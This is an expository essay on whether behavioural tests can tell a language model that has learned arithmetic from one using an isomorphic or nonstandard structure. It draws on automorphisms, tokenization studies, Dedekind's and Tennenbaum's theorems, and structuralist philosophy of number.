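# Can behavioural tests show that a model has learned arithmetic rather than an isomorphic structure?

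## Arithmetic, isomorphic copies and what a test can observe

Arithmetic is the theory of the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on) and of operations on them such as addition. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, learn to predict the next piece of a text, and many have come to answer sums correctly as a result. Testers usually assess this ability with a behavioural test, in which they set the inputs and record the outputs without looking inside the model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that such tests require only some runs of the model and a comparison with reference answers. It adds that good results on a finite set of items do not guarantee any particular mechanism, meaning the internal causal process that turns an input into an output.

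Logic strengthens this caveat, because mathematicians can easily build structures that match arithmetic in every fact but differ in which element plays the role of which number. A model might have learned one of these structures. Whether any question could reveal this depends on how numerals get into the model and how answers get out.

### Structures and their copies

A structure is a collection of elements together with operations and relations on them. The natural numbers with addition form one structure, and the same numbers with addition and multiplication form a richer one. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching between two structures that preserves every operation and relation. Written numerals are a familiar example. The neuroscientist David Marr notes in *Vision* (1982) that thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Converting decimal numerals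 to binary preserves addition, so adding two converted numerals gives the binary form of their decimal sum.

An automorphism is an isomorphism from a structure to itself, a relabelling that leaves all its facts unchanged. Changing the sign of every integer is an automorphism of the integers under addition. For example, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes −3 + −4 = −7, which is still true. The natural numbers under addition have only the trivial automorphism, which maps every number to itself. Every positive number is a sum of ones, so a relabelling that preserves addition is determined by where it sends 1. If it sends 1 to 2, it sends every number to an even number and leaves the odd numbers unused, so it is not an automorphism.

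Isomorphic copies are easy to construct. In *Structure and Categoricity*, Button and Walsh (2015) describe the general method, which they call the Push-Through Construction. It matches the elements of any structure one-to-one with the elements of some collection, then defines operations on the collection that correspond to the original ones under that matching. The result is always isomorphic to the original. The new elements can be different objects, as in the two ways of building numbers out of sets that the philosopher Paul Benacerraf made famous, or the old elements in a new arrangement. For most mathematical purposes it makes no difference which copy one uses, and "the natural number structure" usually means the whole family of copies.

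### A copy with 3 and 5 exchanged

Let p be the rule that exchanges 3 and 5 and leaves every other number alone, and let p⁻¹ be the rule that undoes it (here p⁻¹ is the same rule as p, but the recipe is easier to follow with both symbols). Define a new operation:

a ⊕ b = p(p⁻¹(a) + p⁻¹(b))

The operation ⊕ undoes the exchange on both operands, adds as usual, then redoes the exchange on the result. For 1 ⊕ 2, the first step changes nothing, the addition gives 3, and p turns 3 into 5, so 1 ⊕ 2 = 5. In this copy, the elements 3 and 5 swap the roles they have in ordinary arithmetic. Counting up from zero by repeated ⊕ 1 gives 0, 1, 2, 5, 4, 3, 6, 7 and so on in the usual order. The order and grouping of the operands still make no difference, and 0 still has no effect.

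If a machine computes ⊕ and we read its inputs and outputs as ordinary numerals, it answers 5 when given 1 + 2, so we can tell that it isn't computing addition. Under the same reading, any other relabelling that changes the numbers will also get at least one sum wrong. If the relabelled operation agreed with addition everywhere, the relabelling would be an automorphism, and the only automorphism here is the identity, which leaves every number unchanged.

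The copy still gives correct answers if the machine's encoding and decoding change as well. The encoding maps written numerals to internal states, and the decoding maps internal states back to numerals. Let the encoding apply p and the decoding apply p⁻¹. When asked for 3 + 1, the machine turns the numeral 3 into the state 5, computes 5 ⊕ 1 = 4, and prints 4.

| Sum asked | Answer with ordinary reading | Inside the recoded machine | Answer it prints |
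|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 5 | 1 ⊕ 2 = 5 | 3 |
| 1 + 4 | 3 | 1 ⊕ 4 = 3 | 5 |
| 3 + 1 | 6 | 5 ⊕ 1 = 4 | 4 |
| 3 + 3 | 10 | 5 ⊕ 5 = 6 | 6 |
| 3 + 5 | 8 | 5 ⊕ 3 = 8 | 8 |

For any a and b, p(a) ⊕ p(b) is p(a + b) by the definition of ⊕, and decoding removes the p, leaving a + b. The recoded machine therefore gets every sum right, including sums that no one ever tests, and no behavioural test can distinguish it from a machine that adds plainly. The same holds if the test includes multiplication or asks which of two numbers is larger, provided the copy carries those operations across in the same way and all inputs and outputs pass through the same encoding and decoding.

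### What reaches the tester

A machine that encodes its inputs with E, applies an internal operation f and decodes the result with D prints D(f(E(a), E(b))) for inputs a and b. The tester chooses a and b and records the output, and so observes the composite of the three functions, never f alone. Relabelling the internal states one-to-one does not change this composite, provided E and f use the new labels and D reverses the relabelling.

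Computer scientists have built accounts of physical computation on this composite. *When does a physical system compute?* (2013) works through the binary sum 01 + 10 = 11. The designers decide that a high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. The user encodes the two numbers as voltages, the hardware changes the voltages, and the user decodes the final ones. Different decodings can yield different computations even when everything else in the system stays the same. If the user of a two-bit adder that drops any overflow swaps the meanings of high and low voltage in both encoding and decoding, the same circuit returns a + b + 1, so 01 and 10 give 00. If the circuit is redesigned to suit the swapped meanings, it adds again. *How to Compute Using Quantum Walks* (2020) refers to this second case when it calls physical representation arbitrary and gives the inversion of all zeros and ones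 as the trivial example. *When does a control system compute?* (2026), which continues this line of work, says that instantiation, physical evolution and representation "together implement" the computation.

Input and output are more complicated in a language model. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes new ones. The last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A selection rule picks one, which is added to the text, and the cycle repeats. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) follows the sum 347 + 231 = 578 through two kinds of model. Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 treat each of these numbers as one token, so they receive four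 tokens and must produce the whole answer in one step. Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 split numbers into digits, so they receive eight tokens and produce three, one after another. Tokenization has also changed within model families. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), early Llama models used single digits, while newer ones have a token for every number of up to three digits.

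*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) uses the simplest form of decoding. With the prompt used there, every integer from 0 to 1000 is a single token, so the most probable next token is taken as the model's answer. On sums with three-digit results, that answer is right about 99 per cent of the time. A tester could also record the probabilities of all the other tokens, which would give more information but still only about the model's output.

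Wrong answers also depend on both the model and how its input is split into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4. In *Tokenization counts* (2024), adding commas to the numerals forced the split to start from the right (1 and 234), and accuracy on addition rose considerably with no change to the model. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only about 10 per cent report how the models split numbers, and 69 per cent compare models that split them differently without reporting it.

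Something close to the hidden exchange of 3 and 5 can happen in a real network. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) considers a standard layer of hidden units, which can be permuted in any way without changing the output for any input, provided the weights leading in and out are rearranged to match. Someone could use this to disguise a copied model. *QuaRot* (2024) relies on a similar theorem that the vectors passing between a language model's blocks can be rotated without changing the output if the weights are adjusted to match. The embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share the same rotation (*ARO*, 2026), which corresponds to letting both the encoding and the decoding apply p.

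The parallel is incomplete, however. These manoeuvres relabel units and directions, and hidden units have no numbers already assigned to them. Saying that the permuted network works with different numbers requires an account of which internal state stands for which number. Nothing in a trained network marks where its encoding stops and its operation begins, either. The designer of a cash register has settled both points, but a researcher studying a language model has to argue for them.

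### Five rivals to "it has learned arithmetic"

Suppose a model has passed a test of addition. Someone who doubts that it has learned arithmetic may have any of five quite different possibilities in mind:

1. It computes the same function by another method.
2. It has an isomorphic copy of arithmetic inside, with an encoding and a decoding to match.
3. It follows a deviant rule, one that agrees with addition on every case tested and departs from it on some other case.
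4. It has learned a structure that obeys the same laws as arithmetic without being isomorphic to it.
5. It has the structure of the numbers and cannot apply it to anything.

Only the isomorphic copy involves isomorphism in the strict sense. People often confuse it with the other four, perhaps because the sums so far look correct in each case.

The mildest of these doubts concerns method. Marr separates what a device computes from the representation and algorithm it uses. In his example, a machine can convert decimal numbers to binary, calculate there and convert back, or work in decimal throughout. Either way, it computes addition. Networks can differ in this way after nearly identical training. Baeumel and colleagues trained small models on three-digit sums, with all numbers written units first. A model that produced its answer digit by digit got every sum in a sample of 500 right. Another,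 which had the same digit-by-digit input but had to produce the answer as a single token, got 98.9 per cent right. These scores give little hint of how much the models' internal states differed. Classifiers trained to read the result from those states at the equals sign found all three digits in the second model but only the units digit in the first, with tens and hundreds near chance.

The best-known deviant rule is the philosopher Saul Kripke's "quus", an invented operation that matches addition for small numbers only. The operation ⊕, read through ordinary numerals, is also a deviant rule, and a tester who picks the wrong sums will miss it. With operands from 0 to 99, it differs from addition on 394 of the 10,000 ordered pairs, just under 4 per cent. With operands from 100 to 999, it always matches addition, because neither 3 nor 5 can appear as an operand or a result. Unlike the hidden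 copy, a deviant rule can be exposed by a test, provided the tester asks a sum on which it differs from addition.

Marr's discussion of addition shows how easily one can overlook other structures that obey the same laws. He asks why a cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them, and answers with four rules for a fair bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, nor does their division into piles, and a refund cancels a purchase. He claims it is a theorem that these conditions define addition, but a register that kept only the last two digits of the total would obey all four and charge 10 for goods priced at 60 and 50. Numbers that wrap round in this way, like the hours on a clock, form a finite structure, so they cannot be isomorphic to the whole numbers. Button and Walsh use the term algebraic for theories whose laws are meant to hold in many different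 structures, and they contrast these with arithmetic, which is meant to describe one in particular. Yet the usual axioms of arithmetic also have nonstandard models, with extra elements beyond all the ordinary numbers. So evidence that a trained model respects the laws of addition does not by itself show that it adds. In *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, Kvinge, Coda and colleagues set correctness aside and looked directly for the laws and for number-theoretic properties, with mixed results.

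The remaining question is whether a model applies its arithmetic to quantities in the world. Marr's cash register adds because fair billing requires addition, but a device could do sums faultlessly without anything in it that connects them to prices or to the number of apples in a bowl. A language model may treat the digits 911 as a quantity or just as a string of characters, such as an emergency number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two chemical concentrations was more similar to a target. If the target is 331 and the options are 231 and 357, then 357 is closer in value, but 231 differs from the target by only one character. They found that this similarity between strings could lead models to the wrong answer. A model that can do the easy subtractions on request may still not use them to compare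 concentrations.

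## What mathematical logic proves about identifying the natural numbers

If an examiner could ask a machine for the sum of every pair of natural numbers, with questions and answers in ordinary numerals, the answers would determine which function the machine computes, because two functions that agree on every input are the same function. Nobody can finish such a test, so examiners use general statements instead. They check whether the machine's answers obey the laws of addition, or they reason from axioms that describe all the numbers at once. Logicians have worked out how much such statements leave undetermined, even for an examiner who could check infinitely many of them.

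### Laws that several operations share

Addition is commutative (a + b = b + a) and associative ((a + b) + c = a + (b + c)), and 0 is its identity element (a + 0 = a). The same laws hold for max(a, b), which returns the larger of two natural numbers, and for addition modulo 10²⁰, which works on the numbers below 10²⁰ and keeps only the last twenty digits of each total. A machine that computes max would pass every test of the three laws but answer 1 when asked for 1 + 1. A machine that adds modulo 10²⁰ is harder to detect, because its answer is correct whenever the total is below 10²⁰.

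Further laws rule out both. In the table, a ∘ b is the result of the operation, and "next" means next in the ordinary counting order. The last row is the earlier copy of arithmetic with 3 and 5 swapped, read using ordinary numerals.

| Operation | Commutative, associative, identity 0 | a ∘ b = a ∘ c only if b = c | a ∘ b = 0 only if a and b are 0 | a ∘ next(b) = next(a ∘ b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
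| Addition | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximum | yes | no: max(3, 1) = max(3, 2) | yes | no |
| Addition modulo 10²⁰ | yes | yes | no: 1 and 10²⁰ − 1 give 0 | no |
| Copy with 3 and 5 exchanged | yes | yes | yes | no: 1 ∘ 2 = 5, but next(1 ∘ 1) = 3 |

The exchanged copy obeys every law that mentions only the operation and its identity, because it is isomorphic to addition. It fails only the law in the last column, which uses the ordinary counting order. Together with a + 0 = a, that law identifies addition, because it makes a + 1 the number after a, a + 2 the number after that, and so on up to a + b for any b. But the examiner has to fix the counting order in advance and still has infinitely many cases to check.

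### Deciphering an unknown script

Now suppose the examiner receives the complete addition table of the natural numbers in an unfamiliar script and has to work out which symbol stands for which number. Whether this is possible depends on the table's automorphisms, the relabellings that leave every fact in it unchanged. If the table has a nontrivial automorphism, it fits at least two readings equally well.

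The only relabelling of the natural numbers that preserves addition is the trivial one, which leaves every number unchanged. Every positive n is a sum of n ones, so a relabelling f that preserves addition satisfies f(n) = n × f(1), and it can reach every number only if f(1) = 1. The Open Logic Project's *Models of Arithmetic*, a chapter of a free textbook on logic, proves a similar result for the full language of arithmetic. If a structure is isomorphic to the natural numbers, there is exactly one isomorphism between them.

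So the examiner can work out from the table which number each symbol stands for. Zero is the only symbol x with x + x = x. One is the only other symbol that is not the sum of two non-zero symbols. Two is one plus one, and the rest follow. In the table of the copy with 3 and 5 exchanged, the examiner would find the symbol 5 in the role of three and conclude that someone had swapped two numerals. The recoded machine described earlier undoes the exchange before it prints, so its output does not reveal the swap.

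The integers also allow the change of sign mentioned earlier, because f reaches every integer if f(1) is 1 or −1. An examiner who sees only sums of integers in an unknown script therefore can't tell the positive integers from the negative ones. Seeing products as well would let the examiner distinguish them, because 1 × 1 = 1 but (−1) × (−1) is not −1.

Addition modulo a prime p, on which researchers often train small networks, has p − 1 automorphisms. An automorphism f can send 1 to any non-zero number k, because the multiples of k run through all the numbers from 0 to p − 1 before they repeat. Modulo 7, for instance, multiplying every number by 3 turns 2 + 6 = 1 into 6 + 4 = 3, which is also true. If the modulus is not prime, the multiplier must share no factor with it except 1. For the modulus 10²⁰, the possible multipliers are the 4 × 10¹⁹ numbers below 10²⁰ that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

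These symmetries also affect hidden copies. To exchange 3 and 5 inside a machine that adds natural numbers, the designer has to change the internal operation as well as the encoding and decoding. But a machine that adds modulo 7 could store each number as three times itself, apply its usual addition, and multiply the result by 5 to recover the answer, because 3 × 5 is 15, which is 1 modulo 7. Complete knowledge of the internal operation would therefore not be enough to tell which state stood for 1.

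Multiplication alone allows the most relabellings. Every positive whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so any permutation of the primes extends to a relabelling of all the numbers that preserves multiplication. If we swap 2 and 3, then 4 × 3 = 12 becomes 9 × 2 = 18, which is also true. A single sum is enough to rule out this swap, since 2 + 2 = 4 would become 3 + 3 = 9. There are infinitely many such relabellings because there are infinitely many primes.

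### Dedekind's theorem

To describe the natural numbers completely, an examiner needs axioms that exclude every other structure. Richard Dedekind showed in 1888 that a few axioms are enough. Zero is not the successor of any number (the successor of a number is the next one). Different numbers have different successors. Any collection that contains zero and the successor of each of its members contains every number, which is called the axiom of induction.

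Any two structures that satisfy these axioms are isomorphic, a property that logicians call categoricity. The isomorphism pairs the zero of one structure with the zero of the other, then pairs their successors, and so on. In each structure, the paired elements include zero and the successor of every paired element, so by induction they include every element. The usual rules for addition and multiplication then determine those operations too.

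The proof requires induction to apply to every collection of elements, including the vast majority that no one could describe. Axioms that generalise over all collections in this way are second-order. Halbach and Horsten (2005), in *Computational Structuralism*, object that this explains the natural numbers using something less clear, the idea of all collections of them. They take results by Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen to suggest that "all collections of natural numbers" may have no single definite meaning, whereas few people have that doubt about the numbers themselves.

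Other philosophers have tried to keep the theorem without the theory of collections. Button and Walsh contrast Dedekind's result, which is about structures and the sentences true in them, with a version by Charles Parsons. Parsons's theorem is a single sentence of second-order logic whose proof uses only formal rules, so no one has to say first which collections exist. *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (2022) explains the motive with an imagined speaker called Kurt, who could believe the Peano axioms (essentially the ones above) without having the concept of a set, and so could not use a proof that relies on sets.

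*Tracing Internal Categoricity* (2020) gives a similar first-order result. If two speakers share a domain but have separate notions of addition and multiplication, and each accepts induction even for properties that mention the other's notions, then their two systems are isomorphic and a formula can define the isomorphism. The result applies to speakers who accept general principles and reason from them. An examiner who has only a list of sums from a machine has no evidence that the machine accepts such principles.

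### Elements beyond every numeral

First-order Peano arithmetic does not refer to collections of numbers. It replaces the single induction axiom with an infinite list of axioms, one for each property that a formula can express using addition, multiplication and the phrases "all numbers" and "some number". In logic, a model of a set of axioms is a structure that satisfies them, which is unrelated to a language model. The natural numbers and any structure isomorphic to them are standard models of Peano arithmetic, and all its other models are nonstandard.

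The existence of nonstandard models follows from the compactness theorem of first-order logic. By this theorem, a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it does. The Open Logic chapter applies the theorem to all first-order sentences true of the natural numbers, including the Peano axioms. It adds a new name, c, and the infinitely many sentences "c is not 0", "c is not 1", "c is not 2" and so on. Any finite part of the enlarged set rules out only finitely many values for c, so the natural numbers satisfy it if c names a number larger than those values. By compactness, some structure satisfies the whole set. Every first-order truth of arithmetic holds in that structure, but c differs from 0, 1, 2 and every other number that a numeral names.

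Even an examiner who could verify all of those truths would therefore not have identified the natural numbers. This failure is much stronger than the one with max and modular addition, where the examiner had checked too few laws and one more would have helped.

The axioms place the additional elements after all the ordinary numbers. Each has a next element and a previous one, so it sits in a block ordered like the integers. If x is nonstandard, x + x is in a later block and half of x (rounded down if necessary) is in an earlier one. A third block lies between any two and contains the average of an element from each. A countable nonstandard model therefore consists of the ordinary numbers followed by blocks ordered like the rational numbers. All such models have the same order but differ in addition and multiplication. Smith (2014), in *Tennenbaum's Theorem*, notes that there are as many non-isomorphic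 countable models as there are real numbers.

### Tennenbaum's theorem

It is easy to describe the order of these elements but surprisingly hard to say how to add them. Stanley Tennenbaum explained why in 1959. The elements of any countable structure can be labelled with the ordinary natural numbers, and the structure is computable if, under some labelling, a program can carry out its operations on the labels. Tennenbaum proved that no nonstandard model of Peano arithmetic is computable. In fact, under any labelling, no program can compute the model's addition, and none can compute its multiplication.

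The proof begins with a problem that no program can solve. Suppose we number all the programs and run each one on its own number. Some print 0, some print 1, and the rest print something else or never stop. Suppose also that a program s could separate the first two groups, printing 1 when given the number of a program that prints 0, 0 when given the number of a program that prints 1, and either 0 or 1 for the rest. When s runs on its own number, it must print 0 or 1. If it prints 1, it is in the second group and should have printed 0. If it prints 0, it is in the first group and should have printed 1. Both cases are contradictions, so s cannot exist.

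The next step encodes a set of programs as a single number by matching programs 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on with the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, then multiplying the primes for the programs in the set. For example, 14 = 2 × 7 records programs 0 and 3. For every ordinary number m, some number c records exactly which of the first m programs print 0 within m steps.

In a nonstandard model, the same must also hold for some nonstandard m. Otherwise, "there is a c that does this for m" would be true only of the ordinary numbers. Since these include 0 and the successor of every ordinary number, the induction axiom for that property would imply that the model contains only ordinary numbers, which contradicts its being nonstandard. Logicians call this argument overspill.

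So there is an element c whose prime divisors encode which programs print 0 within a nonstandard number of steps. If a program really prints 0, it does so after an ordinary number of steps, which is within that limit, so its prime divides c. If a program really prints 1, its prime does not divide c, because the axioms imply that no program prints two different answers. The prime divisors of c therefore separate the programs that print 0 from those that print 1.

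Finally, suppose a program could add in this model. It could then check whether 5, for example, divides c. It would go through the elements x one by one, compute x + x + x + x + x, and stop when the result is c or falls short of c by 1, 2, 3 or 4. Peano arithmetic proves that division with remainder always works, so the search ends, and 5 divides c exactly when the remainder is 0. Doing the same for every other prime would separate the two groups, which no program can do.

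Tennenbaum's theorem also holds for some systems of axioms weaker than Peano arithmetic. Kaye's survey *Tennenbaum's Theorem* describes proofs for systems that allow induction only for properties whose quantifiers have an upper limit, and for even weaker systems.

### Nonstandard structures that a program can handle

Without any induction, a nonstandard structure is easy to program. Robinson's Q is a theory of arithmetic that has basic facts about successors and order and the step-by-step rules for addition and multiplication, but no induction. One of its models adds a single element, a, to the natural numbers. This element is its own successor, and any sum that includes it equals a. The Open Logic Project's *Computable Models of Arithmetic* rewrites this model using only ordinary numbers. The number 0 stands for a, and every positive number stands for the number before it. The sum of x and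 y is then x + y − 1 if both are positive, and otherwise 0. To add 2 and 3, a program takes the numbers that stand for them, 3 and 4, and computes 3 + 4 − 1 = 6, which stands for 5.

A machine built like this would get every sum of ordinary numbers right, but "no number is its own successor" would be false of its internal elements. Another model of Q has two additional elements, a and b, and its addition is not commutative, since a + 0 = a but 0 + a = b. The axioms of Q therefore do not prove the general law x + y = y + x, although they prove every instance with numerals, such as 2 + 3 = 3 + 2.

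Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, also has computable nonstandard models, even though it includes full induction for properties that involve addition alone. One such model consists of pairs (q, n), where q is a non-negative fraction and n is an integer, which can be negative only if q is positive. Pairs are added component by component, so (1/2, −3) + (1/3, 5) = (5/6, 2). The ordinary number n appears as (0, n), and every pair with a positive q is larger than all the ordinary numbers. The model needs fractions because every element has to be either even or one more than an even element. For example, (1, 5) = (1/2, 2) + (1/2, 2) + (0, 1).

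A pupil who can add fractions could work with these pairs. Yet they satisfy every first-order truth about the addition of natural numbers, because the axioms of Presburger arithmetic prove or refute every sentence in their language. General statements about addition alone therefore can't exclude a rival that is easy to program. Tennenbaum's theorem excludes it once multiplication is included. Because addition on the pairs is computable, no multiplication on them could make them a model of Peano arithmetic. Kaye notes more generally that addition is never computable in a nonstandard model of Peano arithmetic.

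Tennenbaum's theorem also depends on which operations count as basic. Some authors take successor as basic, while others take 1 and define the successor of x as x + 1, and both have the same theory in different vocabulary. Pakhomov (2022), in *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem*, found a less obvious change of vocabulary under which Peano arithmetic has a computable nonstandard model. He starts from a theory of finite sets equivalent to Peano arithmetic and replaces membership with a three-place relation S, where x belongs to y exactly when S(x, y, z) holds for every z. A program can check S for any given x, y and z, but it can't check infinitely many values of z, so it can't use S to recover membership or addition.

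Duarte Maia's *Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem* (2026) extends this to Peano arithmetic plus all true sentences up to any fixed level of logical complexity. Pakhomov had already shown that no change of vocabulary gives a computable nonstandard model of all arithmetical truths. Being able to compute an operation therefore excludes nonstandard elements only if it is the right operation, such as addition.

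### Does the ability to calculate fix the numbers?

Halbach and Horsten use Tennenbaum's theorem to explain how people can mean the standard structure of arithmetic when our first-order axioms have so many models. They start from structuralism, the view that arithmetic is about a structure and not about particular objects, and answer that we also calculate. If we could not work out the sum of two things even in principle, they argue, those things would not be numbers. Addition in the structure we mean must therefore be something a person could carry out by following rules. By Church's thesis, which is widely accepted but not a mathematical theorem, a program can compute whatever a person can compute in that way. Tennenbaum's theorem then rules out every structure except the standard one.

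This needs some refinement, because rules of calculation apply to symbols. Halbach and Horsten therefore take the intended models to be notation systems themselves, with computable operations that satisfy the Peano axioms. Roman, Arabic and binary numerals all qualify. The alternative is to require a symbol for every element of the structure, but then we would have to know that no element had been left out, which is just as hard as recognising the standard structure. An advantage over Dedekind's approach is that a person can learn to add without ever having thought about collections of numbers.

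Horsten, in *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen* (2012), restates the thesis that our principles of arithmetic, together with our use of an algorithm for sums, determine what our number words refer to. He doesn't think the ability to count is enough. If a child always knew which numeral comes next, the child's words would still fit a nonstandard model, since some of these have a computable successor relation. He also considers Arabic numerals shuffled so that no single program could compute the next numeral from any given one. The shuffled system is isomorphic to the natural numbers, but nobody could calculate with it.

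A machine has to carry out its own encoding and decoding, so any hidden copy of the natural numbers it contains must use a computable relabelling. Infinitely many relabellings are computable, including the one that swaps 3 and 5, so the difficulty of telling arithmetic from an isomorphic copy remains.

Button and Smith, in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, accept the theorem and the conclusion that we mean the standard model, but they deny that the argument from one to the other would help anyone who seriously doubted our grasp of that model. They compare it with a simpler argument. A model of Peano arithmetic is standard if every element has only finitely many smaller ones. We know that counting down from any number comes to an end, so our numbers must be the standard ones. No doubter would accept this, because "finitely many" already relies on the idea of a natural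 number. The argument from Tennenbaum's theorem has the same problem, because it relies on the idea of a computable function, which is one that a program can work out in a finite number of steps.

Button and Smith argue that appealing to our practical ability to calculate doesn't answer this doubt. In practice, people add only fairly small numbers. To say that they could add any two numbers "in principle" is to say that they could do so given some finite amount of time, however large, and the doubter will again ask what "finite" means. Button and Smith also distinguish this doubt from Kripke's about quus, because everyone here accepts Peano arithmetic and so agrees on every particular sum.

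Horsten replies that he never set out to convince a sceptic. He assumes that we do refer to the natural numbers and asks how we came to do so, and any explanation has to start from a language we already understand. *Models and Computability* (2014) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same theorem: the meaning of some of our words for computation varies from one model to another. Nuno Maia (2019), in *Tennenbaum's Theorem and Non-Classical Arithmetic*, shows that the argument needs classical logic as well as computability. In a logic that allows some statements to be both true and false, Peano arithmetic has finite models with computable addition, and these are not isomorphic to the natural numbers.

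Button and Smith seem right about the sceptic, but an examiner of machines is in a different position. Smith says it makes sense to ask what aliens are talking about when we study them from outside, using our own mathematics. He is more doubtful that we can ask this about ourselves, because we would have to use our understanding of numbers and set it aside at the same time. We study a machine from outside, as we would the aliens, so the examiner can take "finite" for granted and apply Tennenbaum's theorem without circularity. The examiner must still show that the machine's procedure would work for numbers of any size and that its internal operations satisfy the Peano axioms, including induction, and a list of correct sums doesn't establish either.

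### What written numerals can reach

A test made of written numerals never involves a nonstandard element. Every numeral has finitely many digits, so anyone who counted up from zero for long enough would reach the number it names, and the same is true of the sum or product of two such numbers. Even Robinson's Q proves every correct sum, product and comparison of two numerals, so all its models agree with ordinary arithmetic on these, including the models in which commutativity fails.

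The agreement extends to some general statements. As Smith explains, any true statement that covers only numbers up to a fixed limit holds in all models of Peano arithmetic. For example, "Every even number from 4 to a million is the sum of two primes" is such a statement. Without the upper limit, it becomes Goldbach's conjecture, which no one has proved. If the conjecture is true but not provable in Peano arithmetic, then some nonstandard model contains an even element that is not the sum of two primes, and no numeral names that element.

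In the standard example, logicians assign numbers to proofs so that they can express "no proof from the Peano axioms ends in a contradiction" as a statement about numbers. The Open Logic chapter notes that Peano arithmetic, which is consistent, can neither prove nor refute this statement. It therefore has a model in which the statement is false and some element counts as the number of a proof of a contradiction. That element must be nonstandard, because every ordinary number provably fails to encode such a proof. Similarly, even if a program never stops, a nonstandard model may contain an element that counts as the number of steps after which it stops.

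The general laws taught at school hold in every model of Peano arithmetic, because the axioms prove them. Compactness also gives nonstandard models of true arithmetic, in which every first-order statement has the same truth value as in the natural numbers. So even if a machine correctly judged every general first-order claim an examiner put to it in words, the examiner could not rule out that the machine's structure contains nonstandard elements.

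## Whether anything separates arithmetic from an isomorphic copy

The recoded machine described earlier swaps 3 and 5 on input, swaps them back on output, and gets every sum right. Between the swaps, it uses state 5 where a machine without the recoding would use state 3. Whether this is an error that the tests missed depends partly on what numbers are and partly on what it takes to represent them.

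### Ernie, Johnny and the number 3

Benacerraf (1965), in *What Numbers Could Not Be*, imagines two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before arithmetic. (A set is a collection treated as a single object, and the empty set, ∅, has no members.) Their fathers then tell them which sets other people call numbers. For both boys, 1 is the set whose only member is ∅. Ernie follows John von Neumann's rule, in which the next number is the set containing the current number and all of that number's members. Johnny follows Ernst Zermelo's rule, in which the next number is the set whose only member is the current number.

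| Number | Ernie's set | Johnny's set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {∅, {∅}} | {{∅}} |
| 3 | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} | {{{∅}}} |

Each boy can define addition and multiplication on his sets, prove the Peano axioms, and explain counting, since a collection has three members if they pair off with the numbers from 1 to 3. The boys agree on every sum but disagree about whether 3 is a member of 17, and ordinary people can't settle the matter for them. Ernie says it is, because each of his numbers contains all the smaller ones, while Johnny says it isn't, because the only member of his 17 is 16.

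Benacerraf argues that if 3 were a set, it would have to be one particular set, and there would have to be some reason to choose that set over its rivals. But the two accounts differ only on points unrelated to how anyone uses number words, such as what the members of 17 are. He thinks it absurd that 3 could be Ernie's set if no possible argument could support saying so, and he concludes that numbers are not sets. He then extends the conclusion to objects of every kind. "Any object can play the role of 3", he writes, provided that the other objects in the sequence play their roles too.

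*Breaking the Tie* (2023) challenges the premise that no reason favours one account, arguing that there are metaphysically relevant reasons to prefer von Neumann's sets. If so, Johnny is wrong about what 3 is. It would still be odd to say that he hasn't learned arithmetic, since he can calculate, count and prove theorems as well as Ernie. The challenge therefore bears more on what numbers are than on whether a machine has learned to work with them.

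### Numbers as positions

On Benacerraf's view, arithmetic describes what all sequences of the right form have in common, and being 3 is nothing more than coming after 2 and before 4. Later structuralists developed this idea but disagree about what exists. Stewart Shapiro and Michael Resnik treat structures as abstract things in their own right and numbers as positions in them, as goalkeeper is a position in a football team whoever fills it. Geoffrey Hellman avoids abstract positions and takes arithmetic to describe what would be true in any possible system with the right structure. None of them thinks that arithmetic is about one isomorphic copy rather than another.

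If structuralism is right, the recoded machine has the structure of arithmetic. Its state 5 comes after its state 2 and before its state 4, so it fills the position of three. We called it "5" only because we built the copy by rearranging the ordinary numbers. On this view, learning a strictly isomorphic structure is the same as learning arithmetic. The argument doesn't apply to addition modulo 10²⁰, because it isn't isomorphic to the addition of natural numbers.

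The machine that computes ⊕ without recoding, and so answers 5 to 1 + 2, is a more awkward case. A structuralist can say that it does correct arithmetic in a notation where "5" names three. A tester who expects ordinary notation will still reasonably mark the answer wrong, so the machine may fail the test despite having the right structure.

Structure alone doesn't always determine which position is which. *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers* (Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels, 2022) gives the example of i and −i, the two square roots of −1. Swapping every complex number a + bi with its conjugate a − bi preserves every fact of complex arithmetic, so the structure doesn't distinguish i from −i. The natural numbers don't have this problem, but addition modulo 7 does, because of the automorphisms described earlier.

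Even if arithmetic is about a structure, learning it takes more than having that structure. A row of a hundred fence posts has the same order as the numbers from 1 to 100 without having learned to count. So a structuralist who says a machine has learned arithmetic must also explain what the machine does with its structure.

### Frege's demand that numbers be usable

Gottlob Frege wanted an account of number to explain how we use numbers to count things. *Number Concepts* (Samuels and Snyder, 2023) describes Frege's Constraint, which requires a formal account of the natural numbers to reflect their main practical use directly. Bob Hale and Crispin Wright take that use to be counting. They base their account on Hume's Principle, which says that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and Gs can pair off with none left over. If there are as many cups as saucers, for example,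 each cup can have its own saucer. On this account, anyone who understands what numbers are understands something about counting.

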